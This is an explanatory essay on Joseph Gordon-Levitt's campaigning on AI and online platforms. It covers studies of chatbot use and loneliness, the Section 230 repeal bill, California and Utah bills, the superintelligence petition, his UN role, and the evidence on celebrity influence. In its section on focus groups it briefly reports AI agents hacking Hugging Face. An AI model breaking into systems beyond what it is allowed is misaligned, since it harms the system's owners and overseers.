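The best-known trial is by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more emotionally expressive one, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or about anything the person liked.

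People who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier at the end of the trial, socialised less and depended more on the chatbot. But the researchers didn't decide how long anyone chatted. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps, but someone who had a bad month could still have used ChatGPT more because of it. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole group, but everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether loneliness would have fallen anyway, perhaps because of the season.

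The conditions that the researchers assigned at random are more informative about synthetic intimacy. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 minutes typing, so a warmer chatbot held their attention for longer, as Gordon-Levitt would expect. Yet for the same amount of use, people with the expressive voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less dependent.

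These were light users, and 71.5 per cent of them had never tried a companion chatbot. They may have little in common with someone who spends every evening talking to an AI girlfriend. Each participant received $100, according to the accompanying paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University included the comparison group that Fang and colleagues lacked. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), they assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found that the chatbot had no significant effect overall on people's social health or relationships.

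The strongest evidence of harm is newer and concerns ordinary assistants. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI. The reduction in loneliness was modest, and participants knew which group they were in, so I would want another team to repeat the trial.

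Of these people, 84.4 per cent used AI mainly for productivity. Without it, they asked other people for the help a chatbot would have given. So AI may isolate people just by being useful, even if it never pretends to care about them. Gordon-Levitt's warnings about seductive chatbots don't cover this possibility.

Studies of people who seek out AI companions look worse for the companies but are harder to interpret. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On whether chatbots make people less lonely, The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) summed up the study's answer as "a pretty clear no". The study also tracked major life events, so its evidence is stronger than a single survey's but weaker than that of an experiment assigning companions at random. Stanford researchers who studied more than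 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service for designing chatbot characters, found poor well-being among users with few friends, according to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026). The chatbots may not be the cause, because people with few friends often have poor well-being anyway.

The evidence on young people comes mainly from surveys. Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital questioned about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, Gault (2026) reports that a third had used AI as a companion, and that those who treated it as a friend reported more loneliness. We can't tell from this survey whether chatbots make young people lonely or attract those who already are, and both may be true. About 93 per cent of those surveyed had at least one strong friendship in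 person, so few can be relying on chatbots alone. The Russian newspaper Век, in *Исследование* (2026), reported that digital contact more often added to young people's real friendships than replaced them.

Gordon-Levitt's worst fear is about children who grow up with these products. He says that children's brains need human interaction to develop, and that people who learn about relationships from chatbots will lack empathy. This is plausible, but the products are too new for anyone to have followed children who use them into adulthood. Evidence partly supports his claim about loneliness in adults, and it comes mostly from a trial of people who were using AI to get work done. No one has shown that the products cause loneliness or a loss of empathy in children.

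## Which laws has he campaigned for, and can a UN advocate take sides?

For years Gordon-Levitt argued in general terms that technology companies need rules. Since the autumn of 2025 he has also backed particular measures in California, Utah and Washington, D.C. His support for a bill to repeal Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, caused him the most trouble. Many of the people who objected dislike big technology companies as much as he does.

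### How Section 230 works

If a customer writes on a small gardening forum that a nursery sells diseased trees, and the nursery says this is false, the nursery can sue the customer but not the forum. Section 230 bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of something another person wrote. The forum can also delete some posts without becoming responsible for the ones it leaves up. It is still liable for what its own staff write, and Section 230 doesn't protect it from federal criminal charges or copyright claims.

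Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 because of a lawsuit against Prodigy, an early online service. A user had accused Stratton Oakmont, the brokerage later depicted in *The Wolf of Wall Street*, of fraud. The brokerage sued, and in 1995 a New York judge ruled that Prodigy counted as a publisher because it removed offensive posts to keep its forums suitable for families. A service that removed nothing would have been less exposed to lawsuits, and Section 230 ended this disadvantage for services that moderate.

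Section 230's main practical benefit is that judges can dismiss hopeless lawsuits early. Techdirt founder Mike Masnick estimates in *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Goes To Washington DC, Gets Section 230 Completely Backwards* that an early dismissal costs $100,000 to $200,000 in legal fees. Winning the same case under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, would cost $5 million or more. His figures are rough and partly based on what lawyers tell him, but the gap is plausible because a First Amendment defense can involve years of collecting evidence.

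### The bill to repeal it

The *Sunset Section 230 Act* would repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law. Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. Senate in December 2025 with eight other sponsors, making five from each party. The bill contains no replacement for Section 230, and the rest of its text adjusts other laws that refer to that section.

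The delay is a bargaining tactic that Durbin said could "force Big Tech to the table to negotiate real reform", according to The Washington Times (2026). If the companies refused to negotiate, people harmed on their platforms could sue.

But the sponsors want different reforms. In the Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), the Republican Marsha Blackburn complains that platforms hide behind the law to "censor conservative voices", while the Democrat Peter Welch hopes repeal will protect people from misinformation. They can both vote for repeal, but they would have trouble writing a replacement together within two years, because Blackburn wants platforms to remove less content and Welch presumably wants them to remove more.

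Gordon-Levitt joined Durbin and a group of bereaved parents at a press conference in Washington on 4 February 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had invited him. He published his speech in *Senators are people too*. Speaking as a father and the founder of HITRECORD, he said early message boards were neutral, like telephone companies, while today's platforms amplify whatever gets the most attention. He called the bill "the right first step" and said he wanted it to "pass 100 to 0".

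Critics, including the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, objected straight away. On 11 February Gordon-Levitt answered them in a video, *Explaining My Section 230 Speech*. He said nobody had paid him to support the bill, and that he wanted to reform Section 230 without losing all of its protections. He saw the bill as "a strategy towards reform", because lobbyists had killed earlier attempts.

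This did not satisfy Masnick, who pointed out that Gordon-Levitt had asked every senator to vote for a bill that removes all of those protections. The complaint is fair, because Gordon-Levitt had said nothing in Washington about which protections should remain. But he had called repeal a first step in his speech, so he didn't simply change his mind.

On 13 February, Lorenz devoted an episode of her show to him, titled *Joseph Gordon-Levitt's Internet Censorship Crusade*. In the episode's description on Metacast, she argued that repeal would wipe out small online communities and leave only the largest companies. She also said that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had made repeal central to Project 2025, its plan for a Republican government. This is slightly overstated, because the plan's chapter on communications proposed narrowing the shield rather than repealing it.

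### Is repeal a good idea?

Matthew Herrick's case shows why many people want to change the law. His former boyfriend created fake profiles of him on the dating app Grindr, and more than a thousand men turned up at his home and workplace expecting sex. Herrick said he complained to Grindr repeatedly and that it did nothing useful. Courts dismissed his lawsuit, mostly because of Section 230. A landlord who ignored similar warnings could expect to face a jury. A company that never pays damages for a harm has less reason to prevent it.

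Gordon-Levitt overstated the law, however, when he suggested that families cannot sue technology companies at all. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a car crash at more than 100 miles an hour. The parents had sued over the product's design, not over anyone's post. In 2024 the Third Circuit let a mother sue TikTok for recommending a video of a choking "challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it.

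In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit went further, holding that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued, according to Masnick and Beadon's *section 230*. Masnick considers this a disaster because the law was meant to get lawsuits dismissed early. But the ruling gives families some of what Gordon-Levitt wanted, without Congress acting.

The main objection to repeal is that it would hurt small sites. Faced with a lawsuit, the gardening forum would delete the review, even if the trees really were diseased. Anyone with money could get criticism removed by threatening to sue. Gordon-Levitt accepts most of this. He said in his video that without the shield, legal bills could have put HITRECORD out of business.

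The digital rights group Fight for the Future made a similar argument in an open letter asking him to withdraw his support. Its members and allies expect nervous companies to remove anything about depression, abortion or gender identity, which would cut off young people who can't get help at home. They also urged him to cut ties with the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which they consider homophobic. Durbin's office lists the centre among 15 groups that endorsed the bill. But a different group had invited Gordon-Levitt, so the letter overstates his connection to the centre by calling it his partner.

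Congress narrowed the shield in 2018 by passing FOSTA, which made sites liable for promoting prostitution or helping sex traffickers. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days. Three years later, the government's auditors found that prosecutors had used the main new criminal offence only once. Masnick says the law endangered sex workers and closed online communities without making Meta or Google behave any better.

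Masnick is less convincing when he says that the biggest companies don't need Section 230 and would welcome its repeal. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2021 that platforms should keep the protection if they had good systems for removing illegal material, a much smaller change than repeal. Meta's lawyers also keep invoking Section 230 against lawsuits over harm to teenagers. Repeal would hurt Meta, although Meta, unlike many smaller sites, could survive it.

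That makes the bill a poor bargaining tool. A deadline works best when the other side has the most to lose, but the sites with the most to lose here won't be part of the negotiations. Leaders of a House committee tried the same tactic in May 2024 with a bill to end Section 230 after 2025. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the 1996 law, argued against repeal in the Wall Street Journal and then in an interview with the free speech group FIRE. The bill stalled, and no reform followed.

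Gordon-Levitt prefers a reform from Jaron Lanier, Audrey Tang and the political scientist Allison Stanger. They distinguish free speech, which is what a person posts, from commercial amplification, which is when a company pushes that post to strangers to sell advertising. Lawmakers could keep the shield for hosting and remove it for amplification. The gardening forum would stay protected, while Instagram would be responsible for much of what it recommends.

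I think this is a better idea than the bill he endorsed, though it has its own problems. Search engines also rank what other people write, and so do forums that put the most helpful answer first. Masnick argues that every such distinction leads to long lawsuits about which category a site belongs in, so the legal costs return. Congress could reduce the problem by exempting small sites.

Gordon-Levitt also gets the existing law wrong. He says it treats platforms as neutral carriers, like telephone companies, and so no longer fits the modern internet. As the Prodigy case shows, Congress wrote it for companies that were not neutral and wanted them to keep removing content. He can still argue on other grounds that the law is out of date.

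He said that 10 per cent of Facebook's revenue, or tens of billions of dollars, comes from scams. However, Reuters had reported an internal estimate of about $16 billion for all of Meta, which also covered advertisements for banned goods.

### Would repeal affect chatbots?

Section 230 probably does little to protect companies that make chatbots, the products Gordon-Levitt warns about most. It protects a company only against claims over information that somebody else provided, and it counts anyone who helped to create the information as a provider. When a chatbot tells a teenager that it loves her, no other user wrote those words. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point in a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, and both of the lawmakers who wrote Section 230 have said that it shouldn't cover generative AI.

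A company could argue that its model was only passing on other people's words, for instance when it summarises a web page, but this argument is weaker when the model composes something new. In the best-known case, the mother of a boy who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot sued the company. The company sought dismissal under the First Amendment, not Section 230, and the judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025. So people can already sue over chatbots, and a law on AI companions would do more about synthetic intimacy than repealing Section 230.

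The repeal bill went to committee on 17 December 2025, the day Graham introduced it, and was still there in March 2026, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. There is no sign of a vote since. A California State Assembly analysis describes a nonbinding, bipartisan state resolution urging Congress to pass the bill. The bill expires if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the session ends and Durbin retires.

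### California: one bill signed, one vetoed

On 13 October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill on chatbots and children and vetoed another. Gordon-Levitt called the signed bill a "do-nothing bill" and the vetoed one "a good bill", according to TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Slams Gavin Newsom as ‘Too Scared’*.

The bill Newsom signed, SB 243, requires companies that run companion chatbots to tell people they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child every three hours to take a break, and it must take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Families can sue over violations.

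The vetoed bill, AB 1064, was much stricter. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbot could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or eating disorders, or engage in sexual conversations. Child-safety groups supported it and technology companies lobbied against it. Newsom said it was so broad that it might amount to a ban on minors using these products.

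Gordon-Levitt's criticism of SB 243 had some merit. The law's duties towards children depend on what a company knows about a user's age, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Some child-safety groups had also dropped their support after legislators weakened it. But the law still has some effect, because it lets families sue. Newsom's objection to AB 1064 was also reasonable, because chatbots are unpredictable and few developers could promise that theirs would never say the kinds of things the bill covered.

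Gordon-Levitt thought Newsom had another motive. He said the governor was "too scared" of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited money on elections, and wanted to protect his chances of becoming president. He offered only the timing as evidence. Meta had set up such committees, but the money Gordon-Levitt linked to OpenAI came from its president, Greg Brockman. Newsom had also signed a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models two weeks earlier, which suggests he was not too scared to regulate the industry.

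SB 243 has been in force since January 2026. AB 1064 ended with the veto.

### Utah: publish a plan

On 27 January 2026, while in Utah for the Sundance film festival, Gordon-Levitt testified for about four minutes to a committee of the state legislature in favour of HB 286, a bill sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. National campaign groups helping Fiefia with the bill had put the two in touch, according to Deseret News (2026).

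HB 286 was milder than the other measures he has supported. It would have required large AI companies to publish plans for protecting children and the public, and to report safety incidents to the state. It would also have protected whistleblowers and set civil penalties, according to Route Fifty's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children* (2026). Fiefia stressed that the bill contained "no content mandates" and did not require government approval before a product's release.

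A company could comply with a law like this by publishing a weak plan. But journalists and parents could then compare the plans, and the state could penalise a company that misled people about its risks. Gordon-Levitt did not go into these details. He argued in *Child Safety Before Profit* that AI companies follow only one principle, making money, and so need laws.

The committee approved the bill unanimously, although technology companies complained about vague language, according to KSL's *Actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt visits Utah to urge regulations on 'amoral' AI companies*. The White House, which wants to limit state AI laws, then told Utah's Senate leaders in February that it opposed the bill, Axios reported. The bill seems to have died when the legislature's session ended in March.

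### Superintelligence

In October 2025 Gordon-Levitt signed the Statement on Superintelligence, a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The statement calls for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support.

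In a video quoted in TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development*, he said more simply that companies should wait until "we can prove it's safe" and "the public actually wants it". Proof is a higher standard than scientific agreement and may be impossible to meet, since nobody can prove that a drug or an aircraft is safe in every circumstance either.

He also asked why companies couldn't build separate AI tools to cure diseases or help with national security, and answered that one product that does everything will make more money. Specialised tools can be valuable. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel prize. But general systems have a technical advantage as well as a commercial one, because what a model learns from one kind of work often helps it with another.

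Gordon-Levitt's reasons for signing differ from the petition's, which include loss of control and possible human extinction. He talked about products that would imitate friends and lovers, "seduce your kids" and undermine democracy, which are his usual worries about chatbots and social media. A year later he said people shouldn't be scared of an AI. He can hold both views, but he has not explained how he reconciles them.

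Opponents say a ban would be hard to enforce without inspecting data centres worldwide, and that a country that stopped would fall behind others that didn't. It is also hard to predict which training run would break the ban. No government has adopted the prohibition.

### The TIME dinner

Gordon-Levitt made his harshest public remark about the industry at TIME's AI dinner in September 2026. According to Dodds, he said today's AI companies operate in such a way that "the law should be shutting them down".

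He may have meant that existing law, if enforced, would shut these companies down, which would fit his view that training on people's work without paying is theft. Or he may have meant that legislators should pass laws strict enough to shut down any company that doesn't change its practices. Either way, he was objecting to how the companies behave, not to the existence of AI.

Still, none of the measures he has campaigned for would shut down an AI company that followed the rules. The Utah bill would have required such a company to publish a plan, and the petition would let it keep selling everything it sells today. So his remark at the dinner went well beyond his proposals.

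### Reason's criticism

The libertarian magazine Reason attacked the UN appointment in a March 2026 article that calls him one of the UN's "chief advocates for regulating social media platforms". The UN describes the job differently, but Reason's description fits how he uses it. In the video introducing his role, he repeated his call for governments to step in.

Reason's second complaint is that child-safety bills threaten free speech and privacy. It gives three examples from Congress: a ban on social media accounts for under-16s, compulsory age checks in app stores, and the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would make platforms deal with various harms to minors. Gordon-Levitt does not seem to have campaigned for any of these bills, but the criticism does apply to ideas he likes. He praised Australia's ban for under-16s at the General Assembly, and in December 2025 he praised a Utah law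 requiring age checks, according to KSL.

The worry about privacy is well founded. To keep children out, a platform has to check everyone's age, often with a photograph of an identity document or a face scan. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, said hackers might have obtained the identity documents of about 70,000 users from a contractor. Companies can limit this risk by deleting the documents immediately or by using checks that reveal only a person's age group.

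The danger to speech depends on how a law is written. Reason fears that under KOSA, platforms would remove anything officials might later call harmful. The bill's sponsors have tried to address this by barring enforcement based on the viewpoints users express, though a cautious company might still remove too much. KOSA has made more progress than the repeal of Section 230. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in August 2026, and the House had already passed its own version (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). In November, senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

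Finally, Reason expects the UN post to be symbolic, because the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) has no power over policy. That is correct, but it somewhat weakens the article's other complaints, since a symbolic post can't do much damage to free speech. Gordon-Levitt also lobbied in Utah and Washington before the public knew he had a UN title, so he evidently didn't need one to be heard.

### Has he broken the UN's impartiality rule?

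The rule requires him to respect the UN's impartiality but does not define "impartiality". The dates of his statements help determine whether he broke the rule, because it did not apply to him until he accepted it.

| Date | What he did | Was he Global Advocate? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Told Americans not to vote for candidates who take money from technology companies' super PACs | No |
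| October 2025 | Criticised Newsom and signed the superintelligence petition | No |
| 27 January 2026 | Testified for the Utah bill | No |
| 4 and 11 February 2026 | Supported the repeal of Section 230, then explained himself | Unclear: his term began that month |
| 14 March 2026 | Published a conversation about Section 230 with a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union | Yes, but the UN had not announced it |
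| September 2026 | Said the law should be shutting AI companies down | Yes |

His most partisan remark, the voting advice that Deseret News (2025) reported, came well before his term. It is unclear whether he made the February statements before or during his term, because the UN has not published the day it started. In his account of the trip to Washington, he also wrote that the president who took office after the 2000 election, George W. Bush, had seemed "incompetent and cruel". A UN official would not publish such a remark, even about a president who left office long ago.

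There is no good evidence that he has ever asked for a particular law in the UN's name. In Utah and Washington he introduced himself as a father, a film-maker and the founder of a company, and did not mention the UN. At the dinner, TIME described him as an "actor and advocate". The UN has not publicly objected to anything he said, and it announced his appointment six weeks after newspapers covered his appearance in Washington.

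The UN dealt with this problem in 2019, when the actor Priyanka Chopra, a UNICEF goodwill ambassador, praised India's armed forces on Twitter while India and Pakistan were close to war. Pakistan's human rights minister asked UNICEF to remove her. The UN's spokesman, Stéphane Dujarric, replied that ambassadors may speak in their personal capacity about issues that concern them, but that UNICEF expects them to follow its impartial positions when they speak on its behalf. Chopra kept the role. The UN would have little reason to object to an advocate supporting a bill about website liability after allowing an ambassador to side with one nuclear power against another.

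The UN has acted faster when an appointment embarrassed it in front of many governments. In October 2017, the head of the World Health Organization named Robert Mugabe, then president of Zimbabwe, a goodwill ambassador. He withdrew the title within days, after widespread protests over Mugabe's human rights record. Gordon-Levitt has provoked no comparable protests. The US government has not publicly complained about him, though it might dislike his views on regulation.

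By the standard Dujarric set out, Gordon-Levitt has probably not broken the rule, but I think some of his campaigns fit UN policy better than others. Supporting a child-safety bill is fairly safe because member states promised in the Global Digital Compact to protect children online. Supporting the repeal of Section 230 is riskier. In 2011 the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression and three regional counterparts declared that internet companies should generally not be liable for what others post unless they intervene in the content or defy a court order. The expert does not speak for the UN, but people within the UN system have defended this position for years, and full repeal would contradict it. Gordon-Levitt's later preference for targeting amplification is easier to reconcile with it.

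His remark at the TIME dinner that the law should be closing AI companies raises a different problem. The IGF invites companies to take part on an equal footing with everyone else, and Google, Microsoft and Meta have all given money to its trust fund. A company might reasonably doubt that the footing is equal when the forum's public face says this. An advocate can criticise companies and still be impartial, but this remark came close to telling some of the IGF's participants that they shouldn't be in business.

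People abroad may also confuse his personal opinions with the UN's. *Joseph Gordon-Levitt ostrzega przed zagrożeniami związanymi z AI* (Piwoński, 2026), written for Polish readers, describes his UN role as part of a campaign against artificial intelligence. Neither he nor the UN describes it that way. Whenever he asks for a particular law, he could prevent some of this confusion by saying that he is speaking for himself.

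## Do celebrity advocates change what people know or what governments do?

The UN expects Gordon-Levitt's fame to help people understand digital technology. Effects on attention, knowledge, opinion and policy need separate evidence, because people can notice a celebrity without learning anything, learn something without changing their minds, and change their minds without any government acting on it.

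Scholars of "celebrity diplomacy" have mostly studied celebrities' careers rather than measured their effects. Andrew Cooper, a Canadian political scientist, argued in his book *Celebrity Diplomacy* that stars such as the singer Bono do part of a diplomat's job because they can meet leaders and reach a mass audience. Others dispute the term because diplomats traditionally act for a state, according to World Politics Review's *Beyond Activism*. Mark Wheeler, a British political scientist, studied the UN's celebrities from the entertainer Danny Kaye to Angelina Jolie and George Clooney. He found that they had become more political over the decades, and thought they could win the UN new audiences, though they might oversimplify its causes.

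These are good accounts of how celebrities get access, but they can't show what would have happened without the celebrity. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *The Public Diplomacy Role of Celebrity Diplomats* describes a project on how effective the UN's ambassadors are and says scholars have generally neglected the subject.

### Do people notice?

In British surveys, two thirds of the people asked could not link any celebrity with any of seven well-known charities, including Oxfam, Save the Children and the Red Cross, according to *Celebrity promotion of charities 'is largely ineffective', says research* (2014). Dan Brockington of the University of Manchester and Spensor Henson of the University of Sussex ran the two surveys, of 1,111 and 1,999 people, and nine focus groups for *Signifying the public*. People in the focus groups mostly supported a charity because of something in their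 own lives or families.

Martin Scott of the University of East Anglia got a similar result with a different method. He ran focus groups with 108 people and asked almost half of them to keep diaries of their thoughts about poorer countries. Only 6 per cent of the entries were about celebrities' humanitarian work, and nearly all of those were written in the build-up to Comic Relief, a televised fundraising event.

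Fans don't seem to be a receptive audience either. Brockington found that the people most interested in celebrities were the least interested in the causes celebrities promoted, which they considered dull. The people who liked celebrity advocacy tended to care about the cause already. Markham found in *Celebrity advocacy and public engagement* that the people most interested in celebrity were also the least likely to take part in any form of politics.

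These studies are more than ten years old, and most of them concern British people and distant poverty. Celebrities have sometimes drawn enormous attention to other issues. In May 2013 Jolie wrote in The New York Times that she had had both breasts removed because she carried a BRCA1 gene mutation that greatly raises the risk of breast cancer. On the day her article appeared, the US National Cancer Institute's fact sheet on the operation received 69,000 page views, up from 87 on a day one week earlier, according to Boston University.

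The attention celebrity advocates attract varies widely, even for the same star. Trevor Thrall and colleagues found 404 New York Times stories about Bono's advocacy between 1981 and 2006, but only 21 about the environmental advocacy of Pierce Brosnan, Harrison Ford and Leonardo DiCaprio combined (cited in Brockington, 2011, *Charities and celebrities*). Yet when DiCaprio talked about climate change at the 2016 Academy Awards, he prompted more news articles, social media posts and searches than the previous year's UN climate conference.

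A two-year role may help a little in getting journalists to write about the cause itself. Barojan (2022) compared celebrities who had long worked on a cause with others who had merely endorsed one. Both groups got similarly broad coverage, but journalists wrote more about the cause when the celebrity was a long-term advocate. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from case studies.

### Do people learn anything?

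Jolie's article also shows that people can know about a story and learn little from it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Maryland surveyed more than 2,500 American adults three weeks after it appeared. Three quarters knew about her operation, and nearly half of those could recall her estimated risk of cancer. But fewer than 10 per cent of those who recalled it knew enough to compare it with an ordinary woman's risk, according to Newswise's *Awareness of Angelina Jolie's Preventive Mastectomy Not Linked to Greater Knowledge*.

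Jolie's story may even have led some people to underestimate their own risk. Among respondents with a close relative who had had cancer, 39 per cent of those who knew the story thought their own risk was above average, compared with 59 per cent of those who didn't. The two groups could have differed in other ways, so the story may not be the cause. Most people had heard about it on television, and only 3.4 per cent had read what she wrote.

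In *The effectiveness of celebrities in conservation marketing* (2017), Duthie, Veríssimo and colleagues tested the same problem by showing each of 379 people one of four wildlife advertisements, chosen at random. Three featured David Beckham, Prince William or the naturalist Chris Packham, and the fourth featured Crawford Allan, a little-known expert on wildlife crime. People were more willing to click on the celebrity advertisements but less likely to remember afterwards what they were about. The participants weren't a random sample, as they came from mailing lists and friends of friends. Each man also had his own quotation, so fame wasn't the only difference between the advertisements. Still, the result is a concern for a UN advocate, because people may click on his message and then forget it.

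The best experiment, reported in *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2023), has a distant UN connection. Indonesia's special ambassador for the UN's development goals helped to recruit 37 celebrities and nine organisations with a total of 11 million Twitter followers. In 2015 and 2016, they let the researchers post messages about vaccination from their accounts. The researchers drew the messages at random from 550 that the health ministry had approved.

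The researchers wanted to separate the effect of a celebrity's name from that of her audience's size. Twitter showed readers who had originally posted a message and who had retweeted it to them directly, but nobody in between. The researchers randomly chose whether a celebrity posted a message as her own or retweeted one from an ordinary person, usually a student. When some of her followers retweeted it, their own followers saw the celebrity's name if she had posted the message as her own, and otherwise saw the ordinary person's name instead.

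The message got 72 per cent more likes and retweets when the celebrity's name was visible. Among a celebrity's direct followers, messages in the celebrity's own name got three times as many likes and retweets as messages the celebrity passed on. People evidently prefer celebrities to appear to speak for themselves, although an app posted these messages and the celebrities could not edit them.

The researchers also randomly added a source to some messages, such as a link to the health ministry. Sources reduced retweets by 27 per cent, a result that was only just statistically significant. One explanation they offer is that people share things partly to show their own good judgement, and an official source leaves them less to show. Gordon-Levitt tells people to read the experts instead of listening to an actor, so he may reach fewer people. I think he should continue anyway, because his job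 is to help people understand the subject, and they can do that by reading the sources.

To find out whether people had learned anything, the researchers telephoned 2,441 of the celebrities' followers. They had randomly assigned half of the celebrities to post before the survey and half to post after it, so chance determined how many of the messages each person could have seen. For people who had about 15 more messages in their feeds:

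| Question | Average | Effect of 15 more messages |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the campaign's hashtag | 7.75% | Up about 1.6 points |
| Knew that Indonesia makes its own vaccines | 57.5% | Up about 2.5 points |
| Knew three other kinds of fact about vaccines | Varied | No clear change |

The fact about Indonesian vaccines mattered because of a rumour that imported ones contained pork products. This small gain could be due to chance, since a difference that large would turn up about one time in ten if the messages had no effect. *When Celebrities Speak* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2019), an earlier draft, put the relative gain at 12 per cent, but the final version put it at 4 per cent. People who saw more messages also reported more vaccinations among their friends, but the researchers found no change in whether they vaccinated their own children.

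Celebrities can spread a message well yet teach people very little. A month of posts by national celebrities, on a subject with clear right answers, raised one kind of knowledge by perhaps two or three percentage points.

### Do people change their minds?

Celebrities can shift opinions slightly. David Jackson and colleagues asked 770 American students whether parents and teachers should have an equal say in choosing books for school libraries. Half read that Taylor Swift thought so. Dolan (2024), in *Taylor Swift’s political endorsement*, reports that 39.9 per cent of this group disagreed, compared with 46.9 per cent of those who read the statement without her name. Nearly all of the difference was in neutral answers, and agreement was only one point higher. With so few students, a seven-point gap is on the edge of what chance could produce.

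Celebrities may have more influence when people only have to choose between candidates. The economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore estimated that Oprah Winfrey's endorsement brought Barack Obama about a million votes in the 2008 Democratic primaries. They compared places where her magazine and the books she recommended sold well with places where they didn't.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to test whether people respond differently to the same message about AI policy when it comes from a celebrity rather than an unknown person. The nearest thing is a set of focus groups in July and August 2026, described in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) by the consultancy Engagious. Engagious first tried to persuade people that AI could be catastrophic by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies.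 Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, Engagious replaced the famous names with the story of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, which was much more persuasive.

The groups were small, and the consultancy changed other parts of the script at the same time. But its conclusion fits the larger studies, where a message's content matters even without a celebrity. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while warnings about human extinction had the least. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's effect on the environment, and the positive account reduced support for regulation.

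Gordon-Levitt mostly talks about children and artists' livelihoods, so he has probably chosen his subjects well. It's less clear that he adds anything a good speaker without his fame wouldn't.

### Do governments act?

Street (2024), in *Do Celebrities Make Policy?*, discusses the English footballer Marcus Rashford, who campaigned in 2020 for free school meals during the holidays. The government gave way, and newspapers credited him. Street points out that this shows only that the change came after the campaign. Members of parliament had also pressed for the change, and a minister claimed responsibility for it.

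The political scientist Lena Partzsch distinguishes two kinds of celebrity power. Celebrities have "power with" others when they lend their fame to an existing campaign, and "power over" policy when they themselves change the result. There is plenty of evidence for the first kind and hardly any for the second.

Celebrities can get meetings with politicians. Tony Blair gave Bono and Bob Geldof time that he refused more conventional lobbyists, according to his press secretary's diaries. But Bono also had the support of a professional organisation and later hired a former member of parliament. Madonna had little success in Malawi because the politicians there didn't know who she was, and Gordon-Levitt might have the same problem in countries where few people have seen his films.

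Brockington suggests that politicians may do what a celebrity asks because they overestimate the public's interest in celebrities. Most people clearly make this mistake. In his surveys, 74 per cent of people said that others paid more attention to celebrities than they did themselves, and only 3 per cent said the opposite. Brockington calls this impossible, which is slightly too strong, since a few devoted fans could raise the average.

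A politician's attention may still not be enough. The Utah bill that Gordon-Levitt testified for got through committee and then seems to have died.

### Darfur and Wonder Woman

Mia Farrow, an actor and UNICEF goodwill ambassador, has one of the stronger claims to have influenced a government. In March 2007 she and her son Ronan wrote in The Wall Street Journal that China was helping to pay for mass killing in Darfur by buying Sudan's oil. They called the upcoming Beijing Olympics the "Genocide Olympics" and criticised the director Steven Spielberg for advising the organisers. Spielberg wrote to China's president within days. In April a senior Chinese official went to Sudan and urged its government to accept UN peacekeepers, and The New York Times gave Farrow's campaign much of the credit. Sudan agreed to a joint UN-African Union force that June.

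China had begun pressing Sudan before Farrow wrote her article. Its diplomats had helped persuade Sudan to accept a UN role in principle in November 2006, and its president had raised Darfur in Khartoum in February 2007. The United States was also threatening new sanctions, and other activists had been planning to use the Olympics against China. Farrow probably made the issue more embarrassing for China and sped up its response. The war continued for years after the peacekeepers arrived.

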